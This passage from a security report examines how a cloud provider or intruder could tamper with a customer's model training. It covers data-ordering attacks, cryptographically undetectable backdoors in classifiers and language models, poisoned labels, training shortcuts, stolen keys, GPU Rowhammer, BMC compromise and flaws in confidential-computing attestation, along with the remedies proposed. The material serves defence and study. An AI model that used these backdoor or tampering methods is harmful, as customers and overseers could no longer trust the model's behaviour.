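This attack has two serious weaknesses. The attackers could make the model fail but couldn't choose which wrong answer it gave, and anyone who reads the network's definition can see the odd connection from the input. The backdoor also has no trained weights, so if the hospital wrote its own network definition and loads the returned weights into that, its model won't contain the backdoor. The main risk is therefore to customers who use the provider's model code or who reach the model only through an endpoint.

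A provider can even do damage with **the order of the data**. Take two training steps with the simplest update rule, first on batch A and then on batch B. The gradient for B depends on where the step on A left the weights, so after both steps the weights are approximately

w₂ ≈ w₀ − η (g_A + g_B) + η² H_B g_A

where η is the learning rate, g_A and g_B are the two gradients at the starting weights w₀, and H_B describes how the gradient for B changes as the weights move. If B comes first, the last term becomes η² H_A g_B. The difference is tiny for one pair of batches. Training code normally shuffles the data at random, so nobody controls these terms, but an attacker who chooses the order can make them add up over thousands of steps.

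*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who reorders the training data from a position between the stored data and the training code, for example in the disk software. The attacker trains a small model on the same batches, uses it to estimate which examples are hard, and sorts the data accordingly. On a dataset of photographs, reordering whole batches cut test accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. When the attacker also regrouped the examples into new batches by difficulty, accuracy was close to random guessing for most of the run. A single pass of badly ordered data early in training could leave accuracy three percentage points lower 90 passes later. On a dataset of news articles, though, reordering whole batches made almost no difference.

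Planting a backdoor this way required choosing which images to train on, as well as reordering them. Shumailov and colleagues picked genuine images whose combined gradient resembled the one that images with the trigger would have produced, so some images appeared repeatedly and others not at all. With one trigger, a flag-like pattern, the backdoor worked 91% of the time if the attacker could see the model's weights and 68% if not, compared with over 99% for ordinary poisoning. Results varied widely between target classes, and with a different trigger the highest success rate was 34%.

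A provider with full control has more reliable methods than this one, but here every example is real and correctly labelled, so inspecting the dataset would reveal nothing wrong. To detect the manipulation, the hospital would need a trustworthy record of which examples the run used and in what order. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the random numbers that determined the order came from.

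### Backdoors that no test can find

All these backdoors get past particular tests, but a better test might detect them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that in some cases a provider could plant a backdoor that no practical test would detect.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it find a small change to any application, perhaps to the last few digits of the amount requested, that reverses the model's decision. It could then sell this service to applicants.

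The proof compares an honest training procedure with a dishonest one that also produces a key. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell which procedure produced a model. Here, "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Searching through every possible key would eventually succeed, but for a large model it would take far too long to be useful.

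The strength of this guarantee depends on whether the customer has black-box or white-box access. Goldwasser and colleagues proved three main results, and in their proofs white-box access covers the training data as well as the weights.

| What the customer can examine | Models covered | Unproven assumption | What the provider tampers with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Any classifier, however the provider trained it | One-way functions exist | The network, by adding a signature check |
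| Weights and training data | Random Fourier Features, a method with one layer of random cosines | Certain problems about lattices are hard | The random numbers |
| Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | The planted clique problem is hard | The random numbers |

The black-box result uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The provider adds a small part to the network that treats some of each input as a message and the rest as a signature. If the signature is valid, this part overrides the model's answer. The customer can run as many tests as it likes and will almost certainly never produce a valid signature. Seeing a few triggered inputs doesn't help the customer make new ones.

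The proof requires only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on this too. A customer with the weights might spot the signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide it. Even then, the customer couldn't find an input that triggers it.

For the white-box results, the provider leaves the training procedure alone and rigs the random numbers. A Random Fourier Features model decides between two answers with the formula

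h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

where x is the input. The code draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and never changes them, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. The dishonest provider draws gᵢ and bᵢ from a distribution that looks random but has a pattern along one secret direction. Adding the key to x shifts every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the model's answer.

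To notice the pattern, the customer would have to solve problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers consider these problems so hard that they have built encryption on them to withstand quantum computers. The proof is similar for networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The random weights in these networks vary slightly more in one secret direction than in others. Finding that direction is thought to be infeasible because it is related to the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of points in a large random network that are all connected to each other.

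Even if the provider proves that it ran the right program on the right data, the model could still have a backdoor planted through the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply these numbers, or that several parties generate them together.

They also considered ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. Further training won't always work, because they showed how to rebuild any network, making it only modestly larger, so that gradient descent doesn't change it. A customer who noticed that training had no effect would presumably become suspicious. Another option is to add random noise to each input several times and average the answers. This can defeat a trigger that makes only small changes to the input, but the customer has to know roughly how large the changes are, and too much noise ruins the model.

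The white-box backdoors also have weaknesses. Their key is a set of numbers added to the input, so anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other and reuse the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report a more basic problem with the lattice version, which is that someone without the key can efficiently find changes that manipulate the model even more effectively. It's therefore unclear how much advantage the key gives.

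### What the theorems leave open about language models

The theorems do not show that a provider can hide an undetectable backdoor in a large language model from a customer who has the weights. The white-box results cover networks with a single hidden layer, whose random weights stay fixed. A language model has dozens of layers, and training adjusts all of them over many steps. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors could survive such training. The black-box result is much broader, but it also concerns classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of answers, whereas a language model writes text.

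In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extended the white-box theory to language models. Their result requires honest developers, too, to scramble their finished models with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that hides how a program works without changing what it does. The language-model method also needs a way to hide messages in ordinary text. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and this form of obfuscation is still far too inefficient to use in practice.

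Work published in 2026 deals with more realistic networks, though mostly ones that classify images. Bogdanov and colleagues found a backdoor for deep networks that no one could reliably detect, even with unlimited computing power. It requires a first layer of fixed random weights and places limits on the other layers. It also has a different effect, letting the holder of the key change an input substantially while the output stays almost the same.

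Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, altered the last layers of ordinary image classifiers and covered the changes with random noise. Their triggers worked more than 93% of the time on the photographs that Bober-Irizar and colleagues had used. They proved that distinguishing such a model from the same classifier with only the noise added is as hard as the problem behind the ReLU result. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that this is the wrong comparison, because ordinary training doesn't produce models with that noise in them. The objection seems right for a customer who knows what an honestly trained model should look like, since the noise might reveal the tampering. The objection matters less for someone who downloads a model of unknown history. Eggen and colleagues' own method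 strengthens patterns the network has already learned, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

One result on language models is more encouraging, but it applies only to attackers who poison data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a backdoor enters a model only through the labels on its training examples, a defender can work out the rule that triggers it. A training run that plants the backdoor learns the rule from a certain number of labelled examples, so a defender with the same number of similar examples can learn it by running the same training.

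Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights, training each to give a fixed reply to certain sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After 10,000 trigger examples, one model followed this rule with 91% accuracy on new sequences, and a defender with the same amount of data also reached 91%. A harder rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. The same model got 85% of its training examples right by memorising them, but on new sequences both attacker and defender scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

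To use this result, the hospital would need examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and it probably has none unless something has already gone wrong. The proof also doesn't cover backdoors that enter through the weights or the random numbers, both of which a dishonest provider controls.

### Cheating to save money

A provider may also cheat simply to save money, since training is expensive. A customer who pays for 100,000 steps might get 80,000. The last fifth of a run costs as much as any other fifth but often improves the model much less, because the loss usually falls quickly at first and then levels off. The provider could also train on only part of the data.

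Another way for the provider to save money is to lower the precision, the number of digits the machine keeps in each calculation. If the provider stores each number in one byte instead of two, the numbers take up half the memory, and recent chips can do the arithmetic about twice as fast. Some developers choose low precision for their own models, so using it is fraud only if the customer paid for something else. A contract that promises only "a fine-tuned model" may not rule out any of these shortcuts.

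The provider could also substitute a smaller model. A customer who gets the weights could detect this from the file size, because at two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes and one with 8 billion takes up 16. A customer with only an endpoint has to judge from the answers and perhaps from how fast they arrive. The provider could even train the right model, let the customer test it, and later answer routine requests with a cheaper one.

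How a service charges affects which shortcuts are worth taking. If it charges by the hour, it loses money by stopping early and has more reason to let jobs run slowly. If it charges a fixed price per example or per word of training text, it keeps whatever it saves. On rented machines, the customer runs the code, so the provider would have to interfere with the job to skip steps. It could supply slower chips than it advertised, but a customer who timed the steps would probably notice.

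Unlike a backdoor, a shortcut can make the model a little worse on everything, so an ordinary accuracy test can in principle reveal it, but the difference may be too small to measure. If a model is right 90% of the time, its measured accuracy on 2,000 reports can easily be off by 1.3 percentage points in either direction. The test could not reliably detect a shortcut that lowered accuracy by half a point. Even a larger drop would be hard to prove, because the hospital doesn't know how accurate an honest run would have been, and two honest runs can differ slightly.

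### Has it happened?

There appears to be no public, confirmed case of a cloud provider tampering with a customer's training run. Gu, Hong, Shumailov and their colleagues demonstrated their attacks in experiments where they played both provider and customer.

This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. A good backdoor passes the customer's tests, the effect of a modest shortcut can fall within the tests' margin of error, and a customer who discovered something might prefer to settle privately. But a large cloud company would risk its whole business by corrupting one customer's model, and would save only a little by skimping on one job. A quiet shortcut at a small, cheap service that returns only an endpoint seems considerably more likely.

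## Who else in the data centre could reach the training run?

Even if the provider is honest, other people might get into the hospital's training run. Someone could steal the hospital's passwords or access keys and log in as one of its staff. Another customer could rent part of the same machine and break through the barrier between their part and the hospital's. An intruder could take over the hardware that the provider uses to manage its servers.

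### One stolen key

A small team often writes and tests its code in a notebook, a web page that runs code a few lines at a time. A code repository holds the agreed version of the training program, which runs on rented machines. A storage service holds the data and checkpoints, and a model registry lists the finished models and where to find their files.

The parts of a training system need a way to log in to each other so that they can run unattended. Some teams store a password or key in the notebook or in the settings of the training machine. The cloud can also give a job a role, which is a set of permissions. Any code in the job can use the role, including a library that someone downloaded without reading its code.

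In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins describes break-ins by IBM's X-Force Red team to test clients' defences. In one, the team got into a data scientist's workstation and took the login for the company's notebooks. One notebook contained the password for the model registry in plain text, which let the team download the models. In another, the team found a key to the code repository on a shared drive and edited the training program. The training environment then fetched and ran the new version, which gave the team control of the training machine. The settings on such machines often contain keys to other systems, such as the company's main data stores. Neither break-in depended on a flaw in the cloud provider's software.

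According to Hawkins, a thief without an administrator's key can still find and copy a company's models with read-only access to SageMaker and to Amazon's storage service. Amazon's standard read-only policy for storage covers every folder in the account, so at the hospital the same key would also let the thief read the radiology reports. A thief whose key allows writing to storage can replace a model's files without permission to change anything in SageMaker.

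An intruder who replaced a checkpoint could take control of the training machine as well as change the weights. Many teams save models in Python's pickle format, which can contain commands that run when a program loads the file. The X-Force team put such a command into a stolen model, uploaded it, and gained control of the machine that loaded it. A command hidden in a checkpoint could run the same way when training next restarts.

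The customer has to apply most of the remedies, because the provider can't easily tell a thief with a valid key from the employee who owns it. The most useful remedy is probably to replace permanent keys with credentials that expire after an hour or so, since a key found on an old shared drive would then no longer work. The hospital can also give each job a role that reads one dataset and writes to one folder. Hawkins recommends multi-factor login, separate accounts for training work, a password manager in place of passwords in notebooks, and checks that nobody has altered a stored model. File formats that hold only numbers remove the risk posed by pickle files.

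These measures limit the damage but don't rule it out. An intruder on a data scientist's computer can still use a short-lived credential until it expires, and altered training code runs with the job's own valid role. A customer of a fine-tuning API has less to lose in one respect, because a stolen key might let a thief use the tuned model but not download its weights.

### Other customers on the same machine

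Besides renting out whole or virtual machines, a provider can run several customers' containers on one operating system or split one GPU between customers. Some data-centre GPUs have hardware partitions, each with its own section of memory. On other GPUs, customers' programs take turns or run at the same time, and the driver and the GPU's memory management keep them apart. Large training runs fill whole machines, so they rarely share a GPU. Notebooks, test runs and small fine-tuning jobs are more likely to share one.

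Containers are a weak barrier because all the containers on a machine share the same operating system. Providers commonly use NVIDIA's Container Toolkit to give containers access to the GPU, and part of the toolkit runs with full control of the machine. In July 2025 the security firm Wiz disclosed a flaw in the toolkit that let an attacker take over the whole machine with a specially built container image. On a shared machine, the attacker could then have read or changed other customers' data and models. NVIDIA rated the flaw 9.0 out of 10 for severity and released a fix.

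Only the provider can install that fix on a managed service. The provider can't avoid the risk by refusing strangers' images, because it sells the service of running customers' images. Wiz advised against relying on containers alone to separate customers. A customer can choose a service that gives each customer a separate virtual machine, so an attacker who escapes from a container still has to get past the hypervisor.

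### Flipping bits in someone else's memory

GPU memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, with the cells in closely packed rows. If a program reads one row rapidly and repeatedly, charge can leak from cells in the neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. This effect, known as Rowhammer, has affected ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to show it on an NVIDIA GPU. They hammered four banks of memory on an RTX A6000 for 30 hours each and got eight flipped bits. By flipping bits in a model's weights, they could badly reduce its accuracy.

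In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a single bit flip to take control of a whole GPU. Each program on a GPU has page tables, which list the parts of physical memory it may use. The GPU stores these tables in the same memory as other data. The researchers flipped a bit in one of their own program's tables so that the table pointed to another page table, which the program could then rewrite. This let the program read and change anything in the GPU's memory, including other users' data. Finding a suitable bit took about three hours, and the attack itself took less than 20 seconds.

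The researchers used this access to copy the weights of a running language model. In another experiment, they changed one instruction in the NVIDIA library that multiplies matrices. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, while their speed changed by less than 7%. The weights did not change, so their hash would still have matched. In a training run, damage on that scale would show up in the loss, but a milder change might not. The researchers also used their access to the GPU to take control of the host, the computer that contains it.

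All of this required error-correcting code (ECC) to be off. ECC stores extra bits that let the memory repair one wrong bit in each small block and detect two. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. ECC takes up about 6% of these cards' memory and can slow them by up to 10%.

NVIDIA had recommended turning ECC on, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found that this wasn't enough. With ECC off, their new hammering method produced 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, depending on the card, compared with 16 for the 2025 attack. At that rate, two or three flips sometimes land in the same block. Two flips crash the GPU, while three can make ECC "correct" the data to a wrong value without raising an error.

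On an A6000 with ECC on, the researchers caused a crash about once an hour, and each crash would send a training job back to its last checkpoint. After four days of preparation, they could also take control of the host in under two minutes. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that this worked on all four vulnerable cards, but the researchers demonstrated it only on the A6000. They had rented the other three from a provider that didn't let customers turn on ECC.

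Two attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also appeared in 2026. GeForge flipped 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060, a gaming card, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that most of the 25 GPUs tested with GDDR6 memory were vulnerable.

GDDR6 is common in workstation and gaming cards, but the GPUs in large training clusters mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor. The table combines the results for individual models from GPUHammer, GPUThor and GeForge.

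| GPU | Memory | Bit flips |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | GDDR6 | Yes |
| RTX 3060 | GDDR6 | Yes |
| A10, L4, L40, laptop RTX 3080, and workstation cards of the later Ada generation | GDDR6 | None found |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | None found |
| A30 and A100 | HBM2 and HBM2e | None found |

This is good news for anyone training on A100s, but failing to find flips doesn't prove that a GPU is safe. Lin and colleagues suggest that the unaffected GPUs may have different built-in defences, which a more sophisticated attack could perhaps get past. The A100's ECC is no stronger than the A6000's, so it would not stop an attacker who caused triple flips on an A100. NVIDIA has also warned that several generations of its GPUs may be affected, including the newer Hopper and Blackwell. The samples are small, partly because GPU memory is soldered in place, which makes large-scale testing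 much harder than with ordinary, swappable memory modules, according to the researchers' GPUHammer website.

*From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026), a study of how one flipped bit can spoil a model's answers, gives three conditions for an attack by another tenant: the GPU has GDDR6 memory, untrusted tenants share it without hardware partitions, and the flips go undetected. A customer can remove the second condition by renting whole GPUs, or preferably whole machines. This costs more, and The Next Web notes that it conflicts with the business of smaller cloud companies that sell shared GPU time by the hour.

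The provider usually controls the other protections. OSG (2026), a US consortium that pools computing power for researchers, relayed NVIDIA's advice to turn on both ECC and the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach. NVIDIA also recommends using data-centre GPUs for work that needs stronger security, and monitoring for memory errors and unexpected resets. According to NVIDIA, a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route from the GPU to the host. The researchers got past both protections, but only by using a triple flip, and they found just one on their A6000. Using ECC and the IOMMU together makes the attack much harder, though no driver update can fully fix the underlying fault.

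Renting a private GPU doesn't help if the hostile program is part of the customer's own job, for instance in a downloaded library. On a vulnerable card, that program could use the same method to escape the limits on the job and take over the host.

### A second computer in every server

Servers in data centres usually contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate computer with its own processor and firmware. The provider's engineers use it to restart a server, update its firmware or change how it starts up, even when the server is off. Security software runs on the server's main processor, so it can't monitor the BMC. Someone who controls the BMC can change what the server runs, and could then read or alter the data, the training code and the weights.

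NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes a review of widely used BMC firmware, which also runs on some of NVIDIA's own systems. Its security researchers found 18 flaws and built nine working attacks, one of which ran code on the BMC without a login. After taking control of the BMC, they got a command line on the server itself without needing a password. They also found a way to turn off Secure Boot, which checks that only approved software loads when a server starts. The BMC firmware lacked several protections against memory attacks that have long been standard on ordinary computers. NVIDIA reported the flaws to the firmware's maker, American Megatrends, so that it could fix them and alert its other customers.

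The security company Eclypsium describes another flaw, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, in the BMC of NVIDIA's DGX servers. A remote attacker could use it without a password to install a lasting backdoor that controlled the models and training data on the server. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, October 2026) reports on a joint demonstration by Eclypsium and NVIDIA, which showed how a compromise of AI infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without being detected by traditional security tools.

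Eclypsium sells firmware and BMC checks to AI cloud providers, so it has a commercial interest in making this threat look serious. NVIDIA's review is more persuasive because it publicised flaws that affected the company's own customers.

The remedies are mostly up to the provider. NVIDIA recommends keeping BMCs on a separate network with no internet connection, installing updates quickly, and logging changes to their firmware and settings. The provider can also compare the firmware on each machine with a known good copy. An organisation with its own cluster has to do all this itself. A customer on rented machines generally has no access to the BMC, and can only ask which of these steps the provider takes.

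### What the last customer left behind

A customer who rents a whole machine doesn't share it with anyone, but other customers have probably used it before. Lin and colleagues and earlier researchers have warned about data left in GPU memory, from which attackers have recovered web pages and model outputs. The provider should clear this memory and wipe the disks before the next customer arrives. The hospital can protect its own disks by encrypting them and destroying the key when it leaves. Its training code can also overwrite GPU memory at the end of a job, though a job that crashes may not reach that step.

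Firmware is harder to clean. In 2019 Eclypsium's researchers rented a physical server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the BMC's firmware and returned the machine. When they rented the same server again, the change was still there. IBM responded by reinstalling the BMC firmware on every machine before passing it to another customer. On most rented machines the customer can't reinstall this firmware, and checking the disk or operating system won't show whether the provider has done so. The customer can ask for a firmware reset in the contract, or choose hardware that produces a signed record of the firmware it started with.

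## Can hardware keep the cloud operator out?

Confidential computing is meant to keep the weights and training data unreadable to the provider even while the processor is working on them. The customer's job runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. The chip also gives the customer signed evidence of which software it loaded, a process called attestation.

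AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud already offer confidential virtual machines, and Azure has added some with NVIDIA GPUs, according to *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

### From an encrypted upload to a released key

Suppose the hospital rents a server with an AMD processor. AMD's form of confidential computing is called SEV-SNP. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains it in detail. Intel's equivalent, TDX, works in much the same way but uses different terms. The hospital encrypts its radiology reports before uploading them and keeps the key.

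When the hospital's virtual machine starts, a small security processor inside the AMD chip generates a random encryption key for it. The chip encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to memory and decrypts it when the machine reads it back. The key never leaves the chip in readable form, so the hypervisor, which could normally read all of the machine's memory, gets only encrypted data.

Encryption alone would not be enough, because the hypervisor still controls where the virtual machine's data goes in physical memory. It could swap two blocks or restore an old one, and the result would decrypt without error. The chip therefore keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each block, and checks the table whenever software uses the memory.

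As the virtual machine loads, the security processor also measures its software. It takes the blocks of memory, called pages, one at a time and updates a running hash:

dₙ₊₁ = SHA-384( dₙ, SHA-384(pageₙ), addressₙ, typeₙ, permissionsₙ )

where SHA-384 is a standard hash function and dₙ is the fingerprint so far. Each value depends on the one before it, so a single changed byte gives a different final fingerprint, and so do the same pages in a different order.

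The virtual machine can then request an attestation report of about one kilobyte. It contains the final fingerprint, the versions of the chip's firmware, whether debugging is switched on, and 64 bytes that the virtual machine supplies. The security processor signs the report with a key that is unique to the chip and depends on secrets AMD put there during manufacture. AMD's root key signs a key for each processor family, and the family key signs each chip's key. Anyone with a trustworthy copy of the root key can check the chain of signatures down to the report.

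The hospital begins the check by sending a random number, which prevents the provider from reusing an old report. The virtual machine creates a fresh pair of encryption keys and puts a hash of the random number and its public key into the 64 bytes. The hospital verifies the signatures, makes sure that debugging is off and compares the fingerprint with the one it calculated from its own software. If all the checks pass, the hospital sends the key to the radiology reports, which the provider holds only in encrypted form. The hospital encrypts this key so that only this virtual machine can open it.

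The protection covers only the chip's encrypted memory, not disks or networks, so the training code has to encrypt every checkpoint before saving it. The hospital, or a program acting for it, has to repeat the whole exchange whenever the job restarts on another machine.

### What a valid report proves

A valid report shows that a genuine chip, with particular firmware and settings, loaded software with a particular fingerprint. But it doesn't show that the software is harmless. If the hospital's training code includes a downloaded library with a backdoor, the fingerprint will still match, because the hospital calculated it from the same library. The check would also miss poisoned examples in the dataset.

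In a typical AMD setup, the fingerprint covers the firmware, the core of the operating system and a small set of starting files. It doesn't cover anything the machine later loads from a disk or the network, which would normally include the training container and its dataset. The hospital therefore has to write the measured software so that it checks the container's hash, and preferably the dataset's, before training begins. Intel's chips have extra registers for recording software that loads after launch. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) reports that AMD's chips have no equivalent.

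The customer also has to know what the right fingerprint is. This is fairly easy on rented machines, because the customer supplies the software. With a managed service or a fine-tuning API, much of the code belongs to the provider, and the customer can't calculate the fingerprint of code it has never seen. The provider would have to publish the code in a form that others can rebuild exactly. Rezabek and colleagues mention that Microsoft at one time put a closed-source layer inside Azure's confidential virtual machines, so customers had no reference value for checking that part of the report.

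If the hospital gets all this right and the hardware works as AMD intends, a dishonest provider can't edit the weights in memory, and it can't replace the training code or skip steps without the hospital finding out. It can still switch the machine off, which no chip can prevent. It can also see when the job runs and how much data moves in and out, and researchers have sometimes recovered secrets from this kind of information.

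The key exchange also has a weakness. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. An attacker could divert a customer's connection without the customer noticing, so that the customer checked one machine's attestation but encrypted its data for another. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The problem affected real products, including the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. Such a diversion would lead the hospital to give an impostor the key to its reports after every check had passed.

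### Bringing the GPUs inside

A protected virtual machine normally treats a GPU as an outside device. A network card can carry encrypted data without decrypting it, but a GPU has to compute on unencrypted data. NVIDIA's solution, introduced with its H100 generation, treats the sealed package containing the GPU's processor and memory as trusted and leaves data in that memory unencrypted. Data leaving the package must be encrypted because an attacker might tap the wires that carry it.

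*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces how this protection works on an H100. The GPU can't provide it alone and needs a confidential virtual machine on the main processor to run its driver. At start-up, the driver and a control processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive separate keys for commands and data. A firewall on the GPU limits which of its controls the host can reach. The GPU then produces an attestation report, signed with a key that traces back to one NVIDIA burned into the chip.

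The hospital's software has to check this second report too, because the processor's report covers only the virtual machine. Without this check, the operator could attach a GPU with the protection turned off. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting to the properties of AI models, makes the check an explicit step between attaching a GPU and trusting it. NVIDIA's design is meant to withstand an attacker who moves GPUs between machines, reinstalls their firmware or controls the server's management computer, the BMC.

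Training on several GPUs adds a third set of wires to protect, those between the GPUs. The GPUs in a server exchange gradients at every training step, usually over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct connection. On the newer Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200, confidential mode encrypts this traffic too.

Outsiders can verify little of this themselves. NVIDIA has published some of the driver code, but the firmware is closed and the documentation is limited. Gu, Valdez and colleagues had to reconstruct the design from patents and by intercepting messages between its parts. They found that an NVIDIA talk and the patents attributed attestation to different processors inside the GPU. They also reported several security findings to NVIDIA. Customers who rely on the system still have to take much of it on trust, but they are trusting NVIDIA rather than the cloud operator.

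### What the protection costs

The most useful figures for training come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran the same jobs on one Intel server with eight B200s, with the protection on and then off. For a model of 41 billion weights, a training step took 13% longer with protection (15.8 seconds, up from 13.95). At that rate, a 30-day run would take about 34 days.

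Encrypting the traffic between GPUs accounted for the extra time. In a separate test, four GPUs combined gradients at 156 gigabytes a second with encryption, down from 185 without it. Encryption did not slow the arithmetic inside each GPU. The GPUs drew slightly less power because they spent more time waiting.

The paper's summary gives the overhead of protection during training as 10 to 13%, but omits the worst result. When the researchers trained the same model with 8-bit numbers, protection made each step 24% longer. They say this is because 8-bit arithmetic shortens the step, so communication takes up a larger share of it, but in their own measurements the unprotected 8-bit step was slightly longer than the 16-bit one. The cause is unclear, so a customer who plans to use 8-bit training should measure the overhead first.

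Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing and so benefits from low figures. Their method is sound because only the protection changed between runs, but nobody else seems to have published comparable training results on this hardware.

Lee and colleagues had found far larger slowdowns a year earlier. NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for protected training on several GPUs, so the team wrote its own encryption code and ran it on the GPUs. On four GPUs, protection made a training step take 8.7 times as long on average across six models. For GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, a step took 41.6 times as long.

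Their explanation of where the time goes is useful even if the totals are out of date. In the method they studied, each GPU computes gradients on its own examples, and then all the GPUs add up their results by passing pieces around a ring. With n GPUs, each piece needs 2(n − 1) rounds, and in every round each GPU encrypts one message and decrypts another. If the software does this k times per training step, each GPU performs

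4k(n − 1)

cryptographic operations per step. GPT-2 XL needed 142 exchanges, which on four GPUs comes to 1,704 operations. Training software normally sends gradients in many small pieces so that communication can overlap with computation, but with encryption each piece carries an extra charge. When Lee and colleagues used fewer, larger pieces, the slowdown for GPT-2 XL fell from 41.6 times to about three.

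Two features of the experiment probably exaggerate the overhead. GPT-2 XL left room in each GPU's memory for only one example at a time, so the GPUs did little computation relative to the amount they communicated. The encryption code also had to run as an ordinary GPU program, whereas a B200 system encrypts NVLink traffic with a fairly constant overhead per byte.

Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead of protection when running a finished model rather than training one. It was 1 to 3% for well-configured systems, but 30 to 40% for some standard software. Each command from the main processor to a GPU took about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. In one test, producing a piece of text required 181 commands and took 2.4 times as long with protection. When the researchers recorded all the commands in advance and sent them as one, the overhead fell to 4%.

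An independent study supports the idea that ordinary users will see more overhead than the best case. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested two language models on a single GPU rented from Google Cloud.

| Measured by | Hardware | Job | Effect of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s in one server | Training, 41 billion weights, 16-bit | Each step 13% longer |
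| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s in one server | Training, 41 billion weights, 8-bit | Each step 24% longer |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s in one server | Training, 43 billion weights, only some of them active for each input | Each step 11% longer |
| Lee and colleagues | Four GPUs, emulated protection | Training GPT-2 XL, standard settings | Each step 41.6 times as long |
| Lee and colleagues | Four GPUs, emulated protection | Training GPT-2 XL, larger transfers | Each step 3 times as long |
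| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Answering requests with two models | 15% and 17% less text per second |

None of these measurements involves more than one server. Companies train all the largest models across several servers, but there appear to be no published figures for doing so with protection on. Protection could slow training much more in that case. Unprotected GPUs in different servers can send data to each other almost directly through their network cards. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, so data must go from the GPU to its host processor, across the network to the other host, and then to the other GPU. They found the link between host and GPU 15 to 19 times slower with protection on. A new standard called TDISP should eventually let a GPU and a network card join the protected area directly, but it was not yet available on their system.

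A hospital fine-tuning a model on one eight-GPU server can probably accept the overhead of confidential computing. A laboratory planning a run on 16,000 GPUs would have to measure that overhead itself, and might prefer a scheme that uses a TEE only for spot checks. Its engineers would also lose detailed timing and profiling of GPU work, which NVIDIA disables in confidential mode because they could leak secrets.

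### Attacks on the memory wires

This protection depends on the chip's signing keys staying secret. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted such a key with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of this kind of attack at about $170,000. They used second-hand electronics, tweezers and a simple soldering iron to build an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and a memory module and records the data passing between them.

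Intel's server chips encrypt the data on those wires, but they encrypt a given value at a given address the same way every time. An observer who sees an encrypted value repeat at one address knows that the underlying data was the same. Chuang and colleagues used such repetitions to work out the key that certifies an Intel machine's attestation reports. The machine was fully up to date, and Intel's checks gave it the highest trusted status.

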